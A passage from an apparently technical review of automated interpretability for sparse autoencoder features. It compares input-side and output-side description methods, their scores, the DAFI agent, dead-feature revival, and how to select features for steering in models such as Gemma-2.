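| Raw, MaxAct and TokenChange | 67.0 | 61.9 | 56.4 | 46.2 | 37.2 | 68.0 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| Raw, VocabProj and TokenChange | 53.1 | 63.0 | 24.3 | 46.6 | 20.9 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 44.3 |
| Raw, all three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 55.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
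| Joined, all three | 57.7 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 28.5 | 75.4 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

MaxAct beats both output-side methods, VocabProj and TokenChange, on every input test. On the output tests, the output-side methods have a clear advantage in Gemma's residual stream and for Llama's neurons. But in Llama's residual stream, MaxAct scored 71.8%, well above VocabProj and level with TokenChange, and in GPT-2's residual stream it was slightly ahead of both. These results contradict Gur-Arieh and colleagues' claim that the output-side methods beat MaxAct on the output tests across all models.

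The output scores are also less impressive once we allow for guessing. In Gemma's MLP layers, MaxAct's 35.1% means the judge recognised about 3% of the features, and VocabProj's 37.2% means it recognised about 6%. The researchers suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. Even the best result in Gemma's residual stream, 66.9%, means the judge recognised about half the features.

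VocabProj's output scores were lower in early layers and rose with depth, as we would expect of a method that ignores later layers.

### Why combining the methods helps

A combined description had the best score in six of the eight columns. Both exceptions were for Llama's neurons, where MaxAct++ scored highest on the input test and VocabProj was about a point ahead of the joined descriptions on the output test.

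Output tokens help a description pass the output test, as expected, but they also help on the input test. Adding them to MaxAct's evidence raised its input score in Gemma's residual stream from 56.6% to about 67%. Promoted tokens often belong to the same kind of text that activates the feature, as in the Hebrew example, so including them can correct an explainer's misreading of the five sentences. Tied embeddings may contribute to the gain in Gemma, but the score also rose in Llama-3.1-8B, which has untied embeddings, from 30.3% to about 37%.

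Descriptions that mention more things probably also score better because of how the test works. A sentence needs only one token that activates the feature, so a longer list gives Gemini more chances to include one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having more words to try rather than from a better account of the feature.

Extra evidence did not always help on the output test. In Gemma's residual stream, VocabProj's score fell from 56.5% to 52.0% when the explainer also saw activating text, perhaps because the description then had to cover two subjects. Combining the two token lists raised the score to 63.0%, a larger improvement than we might expect from methods that often produce similar descriptions.

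Raw combinations did better on the input tests and joined descriptions on the output tests. The researchers suggest that a longer, more informative description helps Gemini write activating sentences, while a concise one is easier for a judge to match to texts. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how they made the descriptions, since the raw method asks for one or two sentences and the joined version strings three descriptions together.

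Another possible explanation is how the tests work. In the input test, Gemini writes only five sentences, and if it spreads them over three descriptions, some will be based on descriptions that don't fit the inputs. In Gemma's MLP layers, the joined descriptions passed this test 31.6% of the time, almost exactly the average of their three parts (31.2%). In the other groups they did better than the average but never matched the raw combination. In the output test, the judge can match the texts to whichever of the three descriptions fits, so a bad one does little harm.

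### Reviving dead features

MaxAct can't describe "dead" features, which never activate on the collected text and account for up to 29% of some Gemma-2 dictionaries. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of them and tried to activate each one using its token lists and descriptions from VocabProj and TokenChange. Gemini wrote 150 sentences per feature from the descriptions, and the researchers built another 1,450 prompts by randomly combining tokens from the lists. A feature counted as revived if any of these prompts activated it.

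This worked for 491 features in the residual stream (62%) and 85 in MLP layers (9.1%). For example, the VocabProj description of one layer-23 feature was about gaming and players. A sentence about player agency and branching narratives activated the feature, and amplifying it made the model write about games.

That example is unusual. Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73%) responded to a two-token prompt consisting of the marker that opens every text and one token from the lists. Only 70 (12%) responded to a sentence written from a description. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the token lists than for the descriptions based on them.

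A two-token prompt is also weak evidence about what the feature does in real text. Because Gemma-2 has tied embeddings, a token near the top of the VocabProj list has a starting vector that points roughly along the feature's decoder direction. If the encoder direction is similar, the feature may fire for this reason alone, especially in early layers. This would help explain the low success rate in MLP layers, since those dictionaries describe the layer's output, which doesn't contain the starting vector directly.

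The experiment had no control with random tokens, so we don't know how many features would have fired by chance. Some presumably would have, given 1,600 attempts per feature. The experiment does show that many "dead" features can activate, and that the usual text sample misses what activates them.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a scan that could provide such a control. They put each of 255,994 Gemma tokens after the opening marker, one at a time, and recorded which ones activated a feature. The scan takes about 512,000 token positions and covers every feature at once. Its two-token prompts can miss features that need more context. One feature at layer 18 stayed off for every token in the vocabulary, but when the researchers put "Despite" before each token, it fired on 39 of them, including "flawless" and "manageable".

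### DAFI, an agent that revises its descriptions

The vocabulary scan is one of the tools of DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), an agent that uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DAFI describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. It scores each part, looks at what went wrong, and revises, for up to ten rounds. For example, its first description of one feature mixed "added" with words about supplements. After five rounds, the description covered only words for adding, in several languages, and the output score was 0.93.

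For the input score, a language model writes some prompts that should activate the feature and some near misses that should not. If $A$ is the share of the first group that activates it and $B$ is the share of the near misses that don't, the score is their harmonic mean,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

The near misses make this test stricter than the input test above. "Foreign languages" would score poorly as a description of the Hebrew feature because most prompts based on it would not activate the feature.

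For the output score, the agent intervenes on the feature in text where it is active, by default at the token where its activation peaks. It keeps the 30 tokens whose logits rise most, $T^+$, and the 30 whose logits fall most, $T^-$. A judge then marks which tokens fit the description. If $\Delta_v$ is the change in token $v$'s logit, and $a_v$ is 1 if the token fits and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

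$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v \Delta_v \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v |\Delta_v|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta_v}.$$

A description's score rises when it covers tokens the feature promotes and falls when it covers tokens the feature suppresses. Liu and colleagues added the penalty for suppressed tokens because their first version, which used only the top ten promoted tokens, gave high scores to descriptions that covered everything.

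Suppose an intervention on a Hebrew feature raises ש by 3, \xd7 by 2.5, מ by 1.5 and "zA" by 1, for a total of 8. It also lowers "the" by 2, the full stop by 1.6 and an Arabic letter by 1.2.

| Description | Credit | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew letters and parts of them | 7/8 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Letters from non-Latin scripts | 7/8 | 1.2/8 | 0.73 |
| Any text | 8/8 | 4.8/8 | 0.40 |

The passing mark is 0.5, so "any text" fails, but "letters from non-Latin scripts" passes even though it is too broad. The penalty applies only to tokens the feature strongly suppresses. If the Arabic letter's logit had stayed the same, the first two descriptions would have tied.

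For the third score, called the functional score, a judge rates from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supports the proposed relation between inputs and outputs. A rating of 4 passes.

### How much better is DAFI?

On 100 residual stream features from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI's average output score was 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. TokenChange scored lowest at layer 0 (10.8%) and highest at layer 24 (46.1%). DAFI scored between 61.7% and 73.3% at every layer tested.

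The comparison gives DAFI two advantages. DAFI can revise its description until it passes, while TokenChange writes one description without feedback from the score. DAFI also measures effects in text where the feature is active, as the score does, whereas TokenChange uses random text. In the larger sample of 250 features from which these 100 came, DAFI's first drafts averaged 32.5%, not far above TokenChange, so most of the difference comes from revising against the score.

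Many descriptions were only just good enough to pass, as we would expect from an agent that stops once it passes. The share of features that passed all three tests was 80.8% with an output passing mark of 0.4 and 80.0% with the standard mark of 0.5, but only 62.8% with 0.6.

DAFI's revisions take many tokens. It used about 758,000 language-model tokens per feature, while TokenChange used 4,840. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, that would be about 12.4 billion tokens against 79 million. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, used far more than DAFI, at 13.3 million tokens per feature with no budget limit, and its output score on 25 features was 54.8%. It makes sense to use DAFI for a few important features and a method that needs fewer tokens to label a whole dictionary.

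DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote the descriptions and judged them, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol judge them again from the same evidence. The two models agreed on whether a description passed in 87.1% of cases for the output score and 80.4% for the functional score. Two people also rated the proposed relations for 40 features without seeing the scores. One rater's pass decisions agreed with the functional score on 95.0% of features and the other's on 92.5%, with rank correlations of about 0.8. Both raters were among the paper's authors. Liu and colleagues report no comparison between human ratings and the output score, so the 66.7% is based only on language models' judgments.

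### Why the two output scores can't be compared

DAFI's 66.7% and the 66.9% that joined descriptions achieved on the three-way output test, also in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, measure different things, and their closeness is a coincidence. The 66.9% is the share of features for which a judge picked the right set of texts, where guessing would give 33.3%. The 66.7% is how much of the change in logits the descriptions cover on average, after penalties. A description that matches no tokens scores 0 on this measure, and one that covers mostly suppressed tokens scores below 0.

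TokenChange appears in both studies, and its results show how much a score depends on the test. It passed the three-way test for 54.9% of Gemma's residual stream features but averaged 27.8% on DAFI's score. The results differ because the three-way test only requires a description to fit one set of texts better than two sets from unrelated features, while DAFI's score requires it to account for individual tokens.

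The tests also measure different behaviour. The three-way test uses text that the model writes after neutral openings, while DAFI's score uses immediate changes in logits where the feature already fires. A feature that promotes Hebrew only in Hebrew text could do well on DAFI's score and produce no Hebrew after "I think". We would have to score the same descriptions of the same features on both tests to compare the two methods fairly.

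### How descriptions go wrong

A vague description can pass a test because it fits many features. In the three-way test, a judge could pick out the Hebrew texts as easily from the description "non-English writing" as from "Hebrew", because the two random features would usually produce English. Replacing the random features with an Arabic one and a Greek one would expose the difference.

Some explainer models produce labels that amount to finding no pattern. Labels from Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits* method, which also shows the explainer the top promoted tokens, include "unclear", "gibberish/randomness" and "seemingly random tokens in running text". These are more useful than a confident but invented theme, because nobody will mistake them for a finding. The label "Words present in questions and video game reviews" is worse, because it sounds specific but probably just joins two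 unrelated examples.

*FADE* (2025), a study of how well descriptions fit features, points out that larger dictionaries have more specialised features. Text produced from a slightly inaccurate description may still activate a feature in a small dictionary but fail to activate its counterpart in a large one. So if scores drop as dictionaries grow, the features themselves aren't necessarily harder to interpret.

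Other features can't be described well in terms of tokens. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of positional features, which track where a token is in the text. Copying features are also hard to describe this way. If the explainer has to find a theme for such features, it will describe the noise in their token lists. Features that promote single bytes such as \xd7 do have a theme, but the explainer may miss it unless the pipeline labels the bytes.

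Prompts and explainer models also affect the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the choice of prompt affected their output-side and combined methods, although the other prompts they tried for VocabProj brought no significant improvement. In *FADE*, stronger explainer models and more activating examples led to better descriptions. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that such choices account for most of the variation in automated interpretability scores.

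Sometimes the explainer doesn't follow the prompt. The prompt for Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method, which produced the "Hebrew language" label, specifies 3 to 20 words. For one feature at layer 5 of Gemma-3-27B, the stored label is the explainer's long, unfinished reasoning. The top promoted tokens were mostly fragments in several scripts, and the explainer wrote that relying on them could be misleading. It then proposed several themes from the activating text without choosing one.

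## When the output effect and the activating text disagree

The Hebrew feature fires on Hebrew and promotes Hebrew because one Hebrew letter usually follows another. A feature that helps prediction should promote whatever tends to come after the text that activates it, so its promoted tokens will resemble that text only when more text of the same kind tends to follow.

### What agreement should mean

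The rule for ideal logit weights from the base64 example also applies to the trigger's own tokens. If $T$ is the set of tokens on which a feature fires, their ideal weight is about

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{next token in } T \mid \text{current token in } T)}{P(\text{token in } T)}.$$

The table works this out for three triggers, using invented frequencies.

| Trigger | Share of all tokens | Share of tokens right after the trigger | Ideal weight of the trigger's own tokens |
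|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew letters | 0.1% | 80% | 6.7 |
| Opening bracket | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| "Barack" | 0.001% | 0.00001% | −4.6 |

The Hebrew feature should strongly promote the tokens it fires on. A feature for opening brackets should promote words that tend to begin a parenthetical, without changing the probability of the opening bracket itself. A feature for "Barack" should promote "Obama" and suppress "Barack". In the last two cases, the activating text and the promoted tokens would give different labels even though the feature works as it should.

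The better comparison is therefore between the promoted tokens and the text after the trigger. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made this comparison in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* for the MLP neurons of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They found the passage that activated each neuron most and checked whether its next token was the one the neuron promoted most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose from layer 11, reaching 3.5%.

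They compare this with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, but that baseline is too low. If "the" is one word in twenty, two words picked at random from ordinary text will both be "the" 0.25% of the time. The neurons still do better than chance, but by much less than the factor of nearly 9,000 between the two figures.

The test is also strict, since it uses one passage and one token per neuron. Some neurons match far better. One in layer 15 has "part" as its top token, and "part" comes next in 92% of its 50 most activating passages, as in "owing in large part". Another promotes "line" and fires on passages like "ship of the", with an 84% match. Someone who labelled these neurons from the text up to the activation would not mention "part" or "line".

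### How often the two descriptions match

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their MaxAct (input-side) and VocabProj (output-side) descriptions by hand for 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, half from the residual stream and half from MLP layers. They sorted the pairs into four groups.

| Relation | Share | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both descriptions cover the same thing | Genres of storytelling on both sides |
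| Composition | 23% | The descriptions cover different aspects that fit together | Fires on political events, promotes units of time |
| Abstraction | 23% | The promoted tokens suggest a broader concept than the activating text | Promotes words about birdwatching in general |
| Different | 13% | The descriptions have no clear relation | Fires on notable places and organizations, promotes words about self-reflection and purpose |

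In the composition group, the activating text and the output effect together can explain more than either one alone. Another of their features fires on text about business competition and promotes "war", which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

The example of a "different" pair is less clear than it looks. The TokenChange description of the same feature centres on the word "general", which appears in the names of many organizations. The VocabProj description also mentions "generalization", so the explainer model may have read the themes of self-reflection and purpose into a noisy list. Two descriptions can disagree because one is bad, even when the feature's trigger and effect fit together well.

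Liu and colleagues found less agreement using DAFI, the agent that revises its own descriptions. They studied 215 residual stream features from five layers of the same model and defined three relations between a feature's activating text and its output effect. In an Equivalent pair, both express the same core concept. In a Shift, they express different concepts connected by a link that the evidence supports. In a Break, no link has been established. Shifts made up 63.7% of the features and Breaks 7.0%, so 70.7% were not Equivalent.

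One feature classed as a Shift responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". A feature classed as Equivalent responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar", "limestone" and "blocks". The example of a Break is a layer-0 feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

Shift and Equivalent are hard to tell apart. A feature that activates on tourism and promotes particular destinations is much like one that activates on construction materials and promotes mortar, yet the two were put in different groups. When two researchers independently labelled 40 features, they chose the same relation for only 70% of them. Shift is also the default category, because the language model that classified the features was told to rule out Break first, then Equivalent, and to label everything else Shift.

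Many of the Shifts look like ordinary next-token prediction. A feature for trucks promotes "load" and "freight", and one for "get it right" promotes "first" and "attempt". DAFI's explanation for the truck feature is that vehicle words evoke transport roles and types. A simpler explanation is that "load" often comes after "truck".

The low share of Breaks also calls for some caution, because the classifier reads DAFI's own account of the link before choosing a relation, and the agent may have revised that account several times to satisfy a judge. For example, one feature fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible" and "disgusting", and the accepted link is that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. A useful control, which Liu and colleagues don't report, would pair each feature's trigger with another feature's promoted tokens and count how many of these false pairs get an accepted link.

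### Why the percentages can't be merged

Averaging the 41% of similar pairs with the 29.3% of equivalent ones would be wrong because the studies' categories don't match. An "abstraction" in the first study could be either Equivalent or a Shift in the second, so the first study's figure for equivalence could be anywhere from 41% to 64%. One study also used logit weights, while the other used interventions. Half of the first sample came from MLP layers, which the second did not include. The 41% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points because it comes from a sample of 100.

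Both studies kept only features whose descriptions had passed tests, so neither gives the share for a whole dictionary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues considered descriptions that passed both the input and output tests. This filter probably favours agreement, because a description based on promoted tokens passes the input test only if text generated from it activates the feature. In the MLP layers, only about a fifth of such descriptions passed that test.

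DAFI's filter removed fewer features. It dropped 35 of the 250 in the pool because they lacked a passing description on at least one side, which left the 215. Breaks would make up between 6% and 20% of the full pool, depending on how many of the 35 were Breaks. Equivalent features would make up between 25% and 39%, so even in the best case most features in the pool do not have the same meaning on both sides.

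### Input scores and output scores

Descriptions depend on an explainer model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, avoided this dependence by giving each feature two numerical scores. Both scores start from $L$, the 20 tokens with the highest logit weights.

For the input score, they took between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and collected the token at each sentence's activation peak. If $T$ is this collection, the score is the share of it that also appears in $L$:

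$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}.$$

For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature there. They then found the token from $L$ that ranked highest in the model's predictions. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary, they calculated

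$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}.$$

The rank factor hardly affects the output score. A token with a probability of 1% can't rank lower than 100th, and in Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens this gives a factor above 0.999. The output score is therefore practically the probability the model gives to one of the feature's top tokens when the feature is amplified.

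A high input score means that the trigger and the top tokens are the same. This can happen because the text tends to continue with more of the same, but in models with tied embeddings, such as Gemma-2, it can also result from the shared embedding matrix. The matrix appears to explain the high score of feature 9508 at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. The feature fires on "primary", and its five highest logit weights are all for spellings of "primary", so its input score is 0.82. Its output score is only 0.000005. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from the word "primary". The labels based on the activating text and the top tokens agree, but both miss this effect.

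Feature 8827 at layer 22 has the opposite profile. Its top tokens are forms of "hair", its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. An input score of 0 means the feature never peaked on any of its top tokens. It presumably fires on words that come before "hair", as a feature that predicts "hair" should.

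Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 6,800 features, 100 chosen at random from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most features had at least one score close to zero, though the paper gives no exact share. Many scored close to zero on both, since features in the middle layers tend to have low input and output scores. About 60% of all features had an output score below 0.01. High input scores were common in the first half of each model and high output scores in the last third, so depth alone would make it rare for one feature to have both.

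The few features that score high on both mainly show how the output score can mislead. Feature 6820 at layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, but amplifying it produced "lenses", which is lower on its list of 20 top tokens. Another feature has forms of "long" at the top of its list, but amplifying it produced "term". The output score counts any of the 20 tokens, so it can't distinguish a feature that promotes its top token from one that promotes the word that follows it in text.

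To check this pattern, the researchers measured how often each generated token occurs next to the feature's top token in ordinary text, compared with chance. Features with high input scores produced words that often occur next to their top token, while those with only a high output score produced words that occur there less often than chance. This is because the latter repeated the top token itself, and few words follow themselves.

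### Choosing features for steering

If a feature's label comes from activating text, amplifying the feature may not steer the model towards the label. Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score can identify the features that do steer. Without selection, 20-token texts from amplified features contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's top tokens. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random did not help. This result is partly circular, because the output score and the success measure are both computed from the same 20 tokens.

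A better test uses AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to an instruction and the presence of a concept. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The two- to threefold improvement claimed in the abstract is relative to scores published with AxBench. Arad and colleagues' unselected features scored higher than those, and selection raised their score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Describing the concept in a prompt still scored about twice as high as the selected features, at 1.07.

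Selection also removes concepts from the test, because each concept has only one feature and dropping a weak feature drops its concept too. The average then covers only the remaining concepts. The output score can show which labels to trust for steering, but it doesn't provide a better feature for the removed concepts.

Later studies disagree about how well the output score works. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and found that it helped on all three. A criterion of their own did better. They amplify the feature, and measure the change in

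$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \ln p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of one of the $k$ most likely tokens. They select features that change $C_k$ most in either direction, whichever tokens are involved. (They describe a lower $C_k$ as higher confidence, which can be backwards. Three tokens at a third each give 1.1, while 98%, 1% and 1% give 3.1. Because they use the absolute change, this doesn't affect the selection.)

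Liu and colleagues compared two ways of selecting features for steering. One used the output score. In the other, a language model read DAFI's descriptions and scores and judged whether the feature could steer. They used 500 pairs of concepts and features and averaged the steering score over different shares of the pairs kept. DAFI's selection was 30.5% better than the output score's and 23.2% better than no selection, which implies that selecting by output score was about 6% worse than not selecting.

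| Study | Model and layer | No selection | Output score | The study's own criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B chat, 20 | 0.293 | 0.546 | – |
| Arad and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B chat, 31 | 0.387 | 0.470 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 12 | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B, 17 | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |
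| Liu and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 20 | 0.140 | about 0.13 | about 0.17 |

Scores in this table are not comparable across studies because the judges, instructions and amplification strengths differ. Liu and colleagues suggest that model size might explain why the output score failed in their test, but the score worked for Wang and colleagues on the same small model, though at a different layer and with other autoencoders. Wang and colleagues' own criterion had an advantage because they compared the steering scores of several subsets of features and kept the best subset for each autoencoder.

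The studies agree more that activating text is a weak guide to steering. Across Wang and colleagues' 90 autoencoders, the quality of labels drawn from activating text had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with steering scores and practically no correlation (−0.07) with how much an autoencoder gained from selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly finds that choosing the features whose activations best track a behaviour is not the best way to steer it. These results are a reason to measure a feature's effect before steering with it, although it isn't settled which measure is best.

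### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a feature's label and its promoted tokens don't match, the feature may be working normally, one of the descriptions may be wrong, or the tokens may be noise. The checks below start with the easiest.

1. Look for byte fragments. Convert each promoted token to bytes and see which characters those bytes can begin or complete. If a column of multiplication signs turns out to be \xd7, a "Hebrew" label and the token list agree after all.

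2. Check the expected next token. List the token that comes right after each activation peak and look up its logit weight. As a control, do the same for tokens from elsewhere in the same passages, which share the subject but not the position. If the tokens after the peaks have clearly higher weights, the feature predicts what follows its trigger and there is no mismatch to explain. If they match what the model writes under amplification but not the logit weights, as with "primary" and "school", the token list is probably an echo of the trigger.

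3. Test whether the label is too narrow or too broad. Write some text that the label covers and some that falls just outside it. A feature that stays off on covered text has too broad a label, and one that fires outside it has too narrow a label. Both can be true at once. For feature 1830 at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the 45 activating examples on Neuronpedia mostly showed the word "the". When Liu and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary, the feature responded to 22 tokens absent from those examples. They included "InThe" and the Italian "nella", which means "in the".

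4. Look for an indirect effect. Ablate the feature where it is active and compare the changes in the logits with the logit weights. Then repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later attention and MLP layers at their original values. Any change that disappears in the second run came through those layers. For copying features, compare tokens by their role in the prompt.

5. Check for suppression. A description's theme may come from the bottom of the token list. If ablating the feature raises the logits of the tokens in question, the feature was suppressing them. This can also produce a false match. A feature that fires where a year is plausible and suppresses years would get the same one-word label from both sides.

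6. Test for interference. Duan uses a statistic that can serve as a first screen, the share of the total absolute weight held by the $k$ largest weights:

$$M_k = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{top } k} |w_t|}{\sum_{v} |w_v|}.$$

With GPT-2's vocabulary and weights that follow a bell curve, the top ten tokens hold about 0.1% of the total. Raising the weights of five tokens by 20 standard deviations increases this share to about 0.3%. The shares are small because tens of thousands of ordinary tokens dominate the sum, so it helps to centre the weights and then compare the shares with those of random directions. A stronger test is whether the closest feature from a separately trained dictionary promotes the same tokens. It also helps to check whether the promoted tokens could ever come next where the feature fires, since Arabic tokens, for example, could not follow French word endings.

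7. Consider whether the feature mixes several meanings. Sort the activating passages by subject and measure the ablation effect in each group separately. If each group has its own stable set of promoted tokens, the feature probably combines meanings that a larger dictionary would separate. This check comes last because later layers can also make a feature with one meaning act differently in different contexts. In that case, the activating passages still have a common subject.

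These checks narrow the possible explanations for the "progress" feature. "Whilst" and "enquiry" are whole words, and neither is a likely continuation of "progress". DAFI measured the effect by intervening on the feature, so we already know its sign, and the result includes the effects of later layers. The remaining explanations are an incomplete label, interference and a mixture of meanings. The next step would be to compare the feature's activation on "progress" in British and American text. If it is higher in British text, the label is missing half of the trigger. If it is the same, and random pushes of equal size raise "whilst" just as much, the British forms are probably interference.

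### One label or separate statements

People need short names to search a dictionary with tens of thousands of features, and for many features one name can cover both the activating text and the output effect. For example, "Hebrew" is a good name for a feature that activates on Hebrew text and makes Hebrew tokens more likely. A combined label can also describe something that neither the activating text nor the output effect shows alone, such as "war in business contexts" for the feature behind "trade war".

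Even combined labels tend to describe the activating text and the output effect separately. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ask their explainer model to cover both, and to connect them only if they are related. The sample answer in their prompt describes a neuron that responds to verbs ending in "-ing" and outputs words about direction or movement. The researchers also had a language model merge finished descriptions into a more cohesive one, but the merged descriptions did consistently worse than the other combinations.

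Liu and colleagues argue that a feature's description should state its trigger, its effect and the link between them separately. For example, if a feature fires on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely", calling it either a cat feature or a cuteness feature would leave out half of what it does. Hoang and colleagues would also separate what a feature detects from whether it matters causally, and would add how its effects vary between contexts. Liu and Deng argue from the feature's structure that either side can be interpretable without the other, because the encoder and decoder are different vectors.

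The table shows how separate statements would look for four features.

| Feature | Trigger | Effect | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew, in the one-layer model | Hebrew text | Promotes Hebrew letters and \xd7 | Hebrew usually continues in Hebrew |
| "pone", in the one-layer model | "pone" in citations | Promotes the full stop | The full stop comes next in the citation |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18, 3690 | "get it right" | Promotes "first" and "attempt" | "The first time" is a common continuation |
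| Gemma-2-2B, layer 0, 2610 | "progress" | Promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" | None established |

The link is the weakest of the three statements. We can test a trigger with new text and an effect with an intervention, but the link is usually a language model's explanation of why the two belong together. In Liu and colleagues' check, the two raters agreed on whether a link was plausible for 92.5% of the features, far more often than they agreed on what kind of relation it was. Plausibility is weak evidence, though, because people are good at connecting unrelated words. The next-token check gives stronger evidence, and if a link fails it, the link entry can be left empty.

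It is better to record a feature's activating text and its output effect separately, because people use features for different purposes. Someone might need the first to detect Hebrew in a model's input, or the second to make the model write Hebrew. A short name can still refer to both, but a name based on one isn't evidence about the other.
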